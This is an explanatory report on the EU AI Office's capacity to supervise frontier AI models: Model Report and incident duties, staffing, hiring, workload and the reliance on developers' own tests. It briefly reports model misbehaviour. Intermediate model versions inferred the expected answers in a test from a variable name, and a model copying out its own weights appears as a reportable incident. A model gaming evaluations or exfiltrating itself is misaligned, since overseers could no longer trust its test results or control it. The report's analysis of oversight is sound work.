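# The EU AI Office's technical capacity to interpret frontier model reports

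## What developers must report to the AI Office, and when

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists enforcement among the Office's tasks, along with developing benchmarks for what models can do, investigating possible breaches and, in other units, promoting the use of AI in Europe. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market a "provider".

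Providers of the most capable models must send the AI Office documents on what those models can do, what risks they pose and what has gone wrong. Office staff then have to notice when a document contains worrying information. How hard that is depends a good deal on what the documents contain and when they arrive.

### Which models fall under the strictest rules

The Act puts the most capable models in a separate category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, describes two routes into the category. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes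 they do if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts who advise the Office.

A provider may challenge the presumption by trying to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Releasing a model as open source does not exempt it from these rules. Models without systemic risk are exempt if used only internally, but models with systemic risk are not (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). It is less clear how far this applies to a model that runs only inside a laboratory outside the EU.

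The compute threshold reflects the technology of 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Code of Practice is a voluntary code by which providers can show that they meet the Act's rules. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The same people must read the paperwork for every unremarkable model above the threshold, which dilutes the attention they can give to the models that matter.

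### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the full text of Article 55 of the Act, which imposes four duties on these providers. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and reduce systemic risks; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

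Of the duties in Article 55, only the one on incidents involves sending anything to the Office. The Model Report and the deadlines in days come from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard replaces it. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in the chapter's objectives that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

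For a provider that has signed, the flow of documents looks like this.

| Document | What it contains | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Notice that a model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk criterion | Within two weeks |
| Safety and Security Framework | The provider's general rules: when it tests, what level of risk it accepts, who is responsible | Within five business days of the company's sign-off, which must come within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release |
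| Model Report | The case for releasing one particular model, with the evidence | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first |
| Model Report update | The revised report and a changelog | Within five business days of the company's sign-off; at least every six months for its most capable models |
| Serious incident report | What happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; further reports every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

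The two-week limit for notifications comes from *Systemic Risk*, an unfinished set of compliance notes by the company BAUER GROUP. The Commission's own account is vaguer on timing, but it says providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. A notification can therefore come well before the model is ready to sell.

The framework comes next. For each of the four risks that the Code singles out (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; harmful manipulation of people), the provider has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached, and give its assumptions. This should give the Office a dated forecast of riskier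 capabilities. The provider has to reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it.

A signatory must give the Office access to its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, so it can wait until release day. The Code requires no waiting period or approval. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) late. Until then, the Office has an interim report with only two of the five parts: the reasons for going ahead, and any changes to the wider risk landscape. The test results can follow later, although the signatory already has them on release day because it must finish its full risk assessment before release.

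### Inside a Model Report

A Model Report opens with a description of the model: its architecture, how the provider trained it and on what data, what it can do, what it tends to do, what tools it has access to, and how all this differs from the provider's earlier models. The provider also attaches the specification of how it wants the model to behave, including the standing instructions the model receives before any user input. The provider must also describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Readers could easily skim past this part because it resembles product description, but it might contain the first sign of a model autonomously creating or improving other AI, which the Code lists as a possible source of loss of control.

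The provider must also justify its decision to proceed, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and how large a safety margin it has left for error, such as tests that miss some of what the model can do. It must name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it made the decision, including whether outsiders had any influence on it.

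That last requirement bears on a complaint in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Martino Lena (2026) argues there that nothing compels providers to disclose, as decisions, the choices behind their safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. This is somewhat too strong for signatories, who must describe the final decision and also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. But the Office gets the material on those key decisions only if it asks, and to ask a good question it has to suspect that a choice was questionable.

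The third and longest part contains the evidence. The provider explains how it identified the risks, how it thinks each could lead to harm, and how likely and severe it judges that harm to be. It compares the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk from the model after elicitation, which is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. It also reports all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and gives human scores on the same tasks where they exist.

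The provider must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks for them. These give the reader a limited way to check the results independently. For example, a score of 40% on a hacking test could mean that the model lacked the skill, that it refused, or that the test software kept crashing, and the reader may be able to tell which from the samples. But five samples could easily miss a rare but dangerous behaviour.

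The same part covers safeguards and their known limits, protection against theft of the model, and the time and access that internal and external testers had. It ends with the techniques the provider plans to use on the model over the next six months and how future models may differ in capability and behaviour.

After the evidence, the provider attaches any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers. If no outside evaluator took part, the provider must justify that. The report ends with anything that changes the risks beyond this one model. The Code's examples are a newly found relationship between computing power and performance that suggests better models are possible, a much more efficient architecture, a method that makes it easier to spread training over many sites, and written model reasoning that humans find harder to follow. Small companies may give less detail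 throughout the report.

### Updates between releases

A provider must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. Examples include more training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident, or a near miss (an incident that could have happened but didn't). If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before customers get the changed version. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish. The limit of five business days begins only after the company itself signs off on the update, so a slow sign-off can delay the update without the provider missing a deadline.

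A provider must send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with three exceptions. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. Each exception is sensible on its own, but the provider is the first to judge whether it applies, so a missing update may mean only that the provider believes nothing has changed.

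### Serious incidents

Incident reports have the tightest deadlines, and these vary with the harm. A signatory must send its first report within:

- two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and cases in which someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the model copies them out itself;
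- ten days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report gives the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the provider's response so far. The provider may leave for later reports any pattern of related near misses and the root cause analysis, which includes the outputs that led to the harm and the safeguards that failed. If an incident takes months to resolve, the final report with the full explanation may come most of a year after the first.

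The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. They reach the Office as background to an actual incident, or through a Model Report update if the provider thinks they undermine its case that the model's risks are acceptable. This is a gap in the Code, because safety regulators elsewhere tend to value near-miss reports for revealing weaknesses before anyone gets hurt.

### What the Office sees and the public does not

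Providers must publish a summary of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and need only describe results and safeguards at a high level. The Office receives the full documents, with redactions only where national security law requires them. These documents include sample transcripts, details of how the provider ran its tests and plans for the next six months, all of which a summary can omit. The Code does not require providers to publish incident reports. The Office can also request records that signatories must keep for at least ten years after release, including a detailed description of the model's architecture.

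The Act's confidentiality rules protect all this information, and companies would presumably write far less candidly without them. But the rules also mean that hardly anyone outside the Office can tell whether it overlooked something. Outsiders can still send the Office information. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers who work with providers and a reporting channel for companies that build on the providers' models.

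### Who has signed, and what the others owe

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but this is the chapter that covers Model Reports, so xAI's are due on the same terms as those of the other signatories.

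Meta, the best-known company not to sign the Code, refused in 2025, saying that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). It had still not signed at the end of July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the first list of signatories, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the September 2026 list either.

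The Act still binds companies that have not signed the Code if they place such models on the EU market. Article 55 requires them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. However, non-signatories are not committed to the Code's deadlines. They must report a serious incident "without undue delay", while signatories have two, five, ten or 15 days, and Article 55 sets no release-day deadline for non-signatories to submit anything like a Model Report. The Office could therefore receive the least information, and receive it latest, about the companies it knows least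 well.

### The powers behind the reports

The Office had to manage without formal powers for the first year of these rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, can:

- demand documents and information (Article 91);
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it (Article 92);
- require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93);
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

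According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal exchanges with a provider, called technical compliance dialogues, and to use its enforcement powers if those fall short. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

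### Records and warnings

A Model Report can serve as a warning if an official understands it and acts on it in time. Suppose a report arrives on release day, and one of its evaluations shows that the new model, with its safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network that the previous model could not get through. An official who reads the result that week and realises what has changed since the last model could get the provider to tighten access before criminals discover what the new one can do. If the report is filed away and not consulted until after a real attack, it is only a record for investigators.

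A report can serve as a record of what a provider knew and did, which somebody can check later. Fines and investigations depend on such records, and a provider that knows it must write down its reasoning may reason more carefully. A report serves as a warning only if somebody receives it, understands it and acts on it while action can still help. The AI Office could keep a complete archive of reports and still miss everything important in them.

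Most of the documents the Code requires work well as records, but their value as warnings varies. An incident report comes after the harm, or at best during it, so it can mainly help prevent the next one. A Model Report comes when customers already have the model, so it can serve as a warning only to the extent that the release is reversible. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards or cut off access within hours, but once a provider has released the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. A warning about such a model has to come before release, and the only documents due by then are the notification and the framework with its forecasts.

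## Who reads the reports: staff, recruitment and pay

Spotting and following up a warning sign in a Model Report takes several kinds of expertise. Staff need to know how developers run their tests and how those tests go wrong, and to judge whether a result in biology or hacking would matter outside the laboratory. A lawyer may then have to turn a doubt into a question that the provider must answer, and a colleague has to notice if the answer is late. At the AI Office, this work falls mainly to two of the six units. The AI Safety unit covers how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the Regulation and Compliance unit covers the rules and whether companies follow them.

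### How many people there are

The best available figure for the safety unit is 38 people, which a Commission official gave to Soares at the end of July 2026. The official put Regulation and Compliance at 34 and the whole Office at 145. These two units, which supervise companies, have about half of the Office's staff, and the safety unit, which looks at the most advanced models, has about a quarter. The other four units on the European Commission's list cover robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for social good, and health.

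Other published figures differ. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament in June that the safety unit had over 40 people, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined figure of 71 for the two units. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

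Most of these figures can be reconciled. Soares's two figures add up to 72, and one departure would reduce that to 71. Touzet's "about 35" is close to the size of either unit alone and half their combined size, so it probably leaves one of them out. The 36 may come from a slightly different date. Virkkunen's "over 40" is the hardest to explain. It might include trainees, people on loan from national governments or unfilled posts, or a few people might have left in the weeks after the reply. The safety unit has somewhere between 36 and the low 40s, and the conclusions below would be the same at either end.

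The Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. When the Commission set it up in May 2024, Euronews reported a target of 140 staff, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. The Office took roughly two years to reach that target. In autumn 2025, it had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to at least 160, but seven months after the deadline it had 145.

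### The 38 further posts

The Commission has also asked for 38 more people, separate from the 38 already in the safety unit. Soares reported that the new posts were a proposal and depended on the EU budget for 2027. Some coverage made it sound as if the new staff had already arrived. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), published the same week, described an Office expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies.

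The European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), supports Soares. It estimates about 40 jobs across the two units, spread over 2027. The jobs depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. The first recruits are not due until 2027, after the Office gained its powers in August 2026.

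The EU's 2027 budget is now law, but it is still unclear whether it pays for the AI Office posts. The European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026) dates the provisional deal between Parliament and the member states to 11 November, and The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) reported two weeks later that Parliament had adopted the budget by 406 votes to 184. Parliament's negotiators won €300 million more than the Commission had proposed, for areas such as research, energy, transport, border management and humanitarian aid. The Brussels Times doesn't name AI supervision among these areas, but this is weak evidence that the posts went unfunded, because the Commission had requested them itself and the negotiators only had to leave them in. The posts can be checked against Working Document II, an annex to the draft budget in which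 the Commission lists its staff, including contract agents, whom it counts as external personnel.

In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office wanted 53 more people to take on new enforcement work and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI products. The later plan for 38 looks like a reduced version of that one, since the Commission justified it with the same new enforcement tasks.

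### What the staff know

After revelations about Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen told the Parliament that most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise helps with cyber offence, one of the four risks that every framework has to cover, but much less with the other three. Someone who can analyse a hacking evaluation may not be able to judge whether a model's answers would help a person grow a pathogen.

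Some of the individual hires are strong. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, which writes Model Reports itself, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies what advanced models can do. Transformer, which named all three, also reported that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two rounds in 2024. That is not many for the whole Office, and not all of them read Model Reports.

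The two senior posts that matter most for reading reports stayed empty for a long time. The head of the safety unit decides, in practice, which concerns go further up the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported on 19 December that Matthieu Delescluse would take the job, which had been vacant since the Office began work in June 2024. Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy, which should help in getting the Commission to act, but also means that the unit's head will depend on others to judge whether a test result is alarming.

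One of those people should be the lead scientific adviser. According to the job advertisement, as Euronews quoted it, the adviser leads the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across the Office's work, with a focus on testing and evaluating models together with the safety unit. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024) that the Commission should look outside its own ranks. They reasoned that the adviser would influence whom the Office hired, that good scientists would want to work under a good scientist, and that EU institutions were very unlikely to employ such a person already.

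The Commission eventually chose an outsider, appointing Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, in the summer of 2026. It had taken applications in November and December 2024 and received dozens, but Euronews found the post still unfilled in May 2025, and so did Bertuzzi in December 2025. Abate was on the Scientific Panel that the Commission announced on 1 June 2026, according to ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers. Politis reported that he had become the Office's scientific adviser by the time enforcement began on 2 August. That was about a year and a half after applications closed and a year after the duties on providers of the most capable models took effect.

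Abate works on the verification and control of stochastic systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Researchers in this field try to prove mathematically that a system that behaves partly at random will stay within certain limits. This is good training for judging how well the evidence in a Model Report supports a claim about safety. His background differs from that of the people Petropoulos and Reddel held up as examples, who had worked on advanced models inside AI companies. One of them was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became head of AI safety at the equivalent American institute.

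The Office has also lost staff. At least two moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer, which identified them from their public LinkedIn pages. In December 2025, Bertuzzi mentioned another recent departure that would lead to further leadership changes. These numbers are small, but if the only person who knows biological evaluations well leaves, the Office may have to wait most of a year for a replacement.

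### How the Office recruits

The July 2026 call shows why replacements take so long. It covers four kinds of job.

- **Technology specialists** develop and run model evaluations, investigate possible breaches and follow technical developments. The Commission names ten specialisms, including model evaluation, security, AI hardware, forecasting and the four main risk areas.
- **Legal officers** investigate breaches and help to write guidelines and procedures.
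- **Operations specialists** sort incoming communications, keep track of dealings with each provider, and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines.
- **Paralegals** manage case files, carry out legal research and make preliminary reviews of documents.

The first three roles belong to Function Group IV, the Commission's top grade for contract staff, and paralegals belong to Function Group III. Lawyers need a law degree and two or three years of relevant work. The call sets no minimum experience for technology specialists and is open to anyone who feels they match one of the specialisms or has a useful mix of skills. This is sensible because young candidates in this field may have more relevant experience than most professors.

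The contract is less attractive. It lasts one year at first, the Commission can extend it to six years in total, and the job is in Brussels. A specialist would have to leave a permanent position elsewhere for a contract whose extension depends on a budget that the EU had not yet agreed when the call came out. The six-year limit also forces out experienced staff, and someone who has read five successive reports from the same company will notice things that a newcomer won't.

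Candidates must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They must also have met any military service obligations and provide character references. The selection then goes like this:

1. The candidate registers in the database of EPSO, the EU's staff selection office, and picks a profile there.
2. The candidate fills in a separate form for the AI Office, with a deadline of 8 September 2026.
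3. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches.
4. The people it picks may have to sit a computer-based multiple-choice test, which every contract agent has to pass for the relevant function group, and may get an interview about the job itself.
5. The Commission may then make an offer, but passing the test gives nobody a right to one.

An excellent candidate who applies correctly in August 2026 could hear nothing until well into 2027, because step three begins only when there is a vacancy. The test in step four is the same for contract staff across the EU institutions, so it does little to identify good model evaluators and can even rule them out.

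The European Commission gives no processing time in the call. Transformer reported in 2025 that hiring took several months. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. Presumably these tended to be the best candidates, since they had the most offers.

### Pay and rules compared

The call lists grades but no salaries. The most recent published range is from 2025, when Transformer found AI Office advertisements offering the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year. EU staff pay very little tax on their salaries. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said that people in almost any sector other than AI would consider the pay good. Technical staff at the leading AI companies, however, could easily earn more than a million dollars a year,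 and a few received packages worth hundreds of millions.

Even the top of the Office's pay range was less than an eighth of what a good engineer could earn at the companies it supervises. No public body could close this gap, but people do accept large pay cuts for work they think is important, and the Office has already persuaded at least one person to leave Google. For such candidates, the delays and the one-year contract may matter more than the salary and would be much cheaper to fix.

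The UK's AI Security Institute is a fairer comparison because it is also a public body that has to compete with the companies for staff. Its figures in this table are from 2025, the latest that Transformer gives.

| | AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145 in July 2026, with 38 in the safety unit | About 250 in August 2025, with about 90 in technical roles |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million to begin with |
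| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
| Pay | Rigid EU scales | Above the usual civil service level |
| Law to enforce | The AI Act | None equivalent |

The institute hired quickly. Petropoulos and Reddel noted that less than three months after it was founded, its staff had a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. Its senior hires have included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up.

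The citizenship requirement is probably the difference that hurts the AI Office most. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said an unwritten political preference for a mix of nationalities also constrains hiring. The team has 38 people and needs one or two in each of several rare specialisms, so such a preference could easily rule out the only suitable candidate.

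The comparison favours the British institute because it has no equivalent law to enforce. Its staff can spend their time on research and testing, while the AI Office has to run investigations that will stand up in court. As Uuk pointed out, many of the institute's staff may also work entirely on advanced models. But this makes the difference in numbers more worrying for the AI Office, which has heavier legal duties and a smaller technical team.

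### New duties from the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, increased the Office's workload when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Office's enforcement powers took effect. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the law makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or a related one, develops both. This covers, for example, a chatbot app that a model developer builds on its own model. The Office, which had mainly overseen models, must now also oversee many of the products built on them.

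The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to a summary of the provisional deal in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the Office's responsibilities also include an EU-level regulatory sandbox. National authorities remain in charge in some fields, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance.

The same law gave some relief by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. But it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Politis, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. If a large developer's own chatbot produces such images, the case now goes to the AI Office.

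Cases of this kind have victims, press coverage and angry ministers. A Model Report showing a gradual rise in a biology score has none of these, and nobody outside the AI Office will notice if it goes unread for another month. When the same two units handle both, they will tend to deal with the visible cases first, even though the report may concern a much larger harm.

### How many people would be enough

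Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the think tank's report found that the projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead.

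Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team could draw on a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases, and it opened its first formal proceedings within months. The AI Office has fewer people for a subject that changes faster, and qualified outside evaluators are scarcer still. In *Regulating AI Agents*, the legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more broadly that overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide.

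In May 2026 Voss and four other members of the Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission about the Office. In a passage quoted by The Next Web, they warned that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

The Commission has answered with headcounts and the request for 38 posts. In her June reply, Virkkunen stressed the technical backgrounds of the safety unit's staff and the help that the Commission's digital department gets from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. She also said that, from August, providers would have to comply with requests for information. This is true, but the power to demand more documents doesn't help a team with too few people to read them.

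If the Commission fills all of the roughly 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 112 people at the end of 2027. Reaching Pour Demain's target by 2030 would then take another 48 people. That seems feasible because the whole Office grew by about 20 people between autumn 2025 and July 2026. Reaching Voss's figure of 200 would take another 88, more than the two units together employ now.

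Touzet, by contrast, told Soares that the Office should respond to the shortage by concentrating its few enforcement staff on the small number of companies that develop the most capable models. The Office could do this immediately and without extra budget, but it would look less closely at other developers, including any smaller one that suddenly catches up.

### A rough workload sum

Suppose that each of the 38 people works 220 days a year and spends 40% of that time on reports, with the rest going to tests, incidents, guidelines and meetings. That gives 38 × 220 × 0.4, or about 3,340 person-days a year for reports. If 12 providers each sent one new Model Report and two six-monthly updates a year, 36 reports would arrive and each would get about 93 person-days. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had 5 to 15 providers in mind.

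Only the 38 is a published figure, and the rest are guesses. The sum also leaves out contractors, the Commission's in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre and the Scientific Panel. The table shows how much changing one guess affects the result.

| What changes | People | Reports a year | Person-days per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 | 36 | 93 |
| Only technical staff read reports, at 60% of the unit | 23 | 36 | 56 |
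| Half of the 40 new posts go to the safety unit | 58 | 36 | 142 |
| Many more models pass the compute threshold | 38 | 100 | 33 |

Ninety-three person-days is a substantial amount of time, equal to one person working for about five months, but staff need to spot a warning in a report much sooner than that. To finish within 15 working days, which is already slow for a model that customers have been using since the first day, the Office needs six people working on the report full-time. Three reports in the same three weeks would need about 19. But 40% of 38 people is only about 15 full-time staff, so the third report would have to wait, or people would have to drop their work on tests and incidents. The Office could have enough staff on average over the year and still be short in the weeks when several leading companies release models at once.

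The 20 extra people in the third row would raise the number available for reports to about 23, enough to handle three reports at once. Filling the undecided posts could therefore allow the Office to read a cluster of reports in time, provided that the Commission hires people who can read an evaluation and not mostly lawyers and paralegals.

It may be hard to tell from outside that a team has fallen behind, because it can still acknowledge every report on time and send each provider a list of questions. The signs would be questions sent months after a release, or questions about missing sections but never about a surprising result.

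The Office can save time by sorting reports, spending five days on a routine update and 200 on a model that leads the field. This works only if the person sorting them can recognise an important report from a quick first look. Under the July call, operations specialists sort incoming communications. The Commission wants them to have experience in coordination and project management, and treats an understanding of AI as desirable but not essential.

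## Judging a single report built on the developer's own tests

Even an expert can misjudge a Model Report on a first look, because nearly all the evidence in it comes from the provider, which wants to sell the model. The provider chooses which tests to run, how much effort to put into elicitation, what score would count as alarming and when it has tested enough. If it makes each of these choices slightly in its own favour, for reasons that seemed sensible at the time, the report can reach a wrong conclusion even though every number in it is correct.

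Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) narrows these choices somewhat. It requires providers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and to give testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks. It also calls for enough engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. But the provider judges first whether it has met these standards, and the Office mostly sees the provider's own account of how it did so.

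### The case for relying on developers

A developer knows its model better than anyone else does. Its staff know what went into the training data, have versions of the model that rarely refuse, and can read its full reasoning. They can also do a lot of testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around the model's safeguards took about 200,000 GPU-hours.

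OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's public safety document, shows what insiders can find. On one protein test, OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and noticed that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers to expect; the name of a software variable included the phrase "single_true". In a hacking test, Astra was given a published flaw in a browser component, failed to exploit it, then remembered a different published flaw and used that to break in. Neither finding could have been learned from the scores. OpenAI also published results that make its product look worse. The Office's safety unit, with 38 people, could not repeat OpenAI's testing and transcript review for a dozen providers.

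However, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured data on Vioxx's heart risks for five years. Both companies knew their products better than any regulator did. A developer's knowledge is a good reason to start from its test results, but it does little to justify accepting its conclusions.

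### How much developers disclose

McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the developer built and graded the test, elicitation, the scores, comparison with humans, and interpretation of the results.

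In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three public reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies to object.

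Of the 23 criteria in the results, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. But the reporting on any single test met fewer. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

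The Code should close much of this gap for the Office, since a Model Report has to cover all three. The study is also small and covers only one field. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that were ahead in reporting these tests, so the rest of the industry probably reported them less well.

A complete report can still describe a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a uniform way to present published test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers pass off complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous evaluation. Better formats help with sorting reports. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal, aims for reports that readers with different levels of expertise can follow, which would suit an office where operations specialists see the documents first. But someone still has to judge the quality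 of the tests, and the following checks are one way to do it.

### What did the developer test, and in which version?

The reader should begin by writing down the danger and the test that stands in for it. Developers cannot ethically check whether a model helps people build a biological weapon by letting them build one, so they test something related. OpenAI explains that it tests whether Astra can find mistakes in laboratory procedures because it thinks novices mostly lack hands-on laboratory skill. This is a sound explanation because it is specific enough for a biologist to challenge.

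It is worrying when a report names a test without showing what it contains. Anthropic's Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" but gave no sample question. As Reed and colleagues point out, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, which would mean very different levels of danger.

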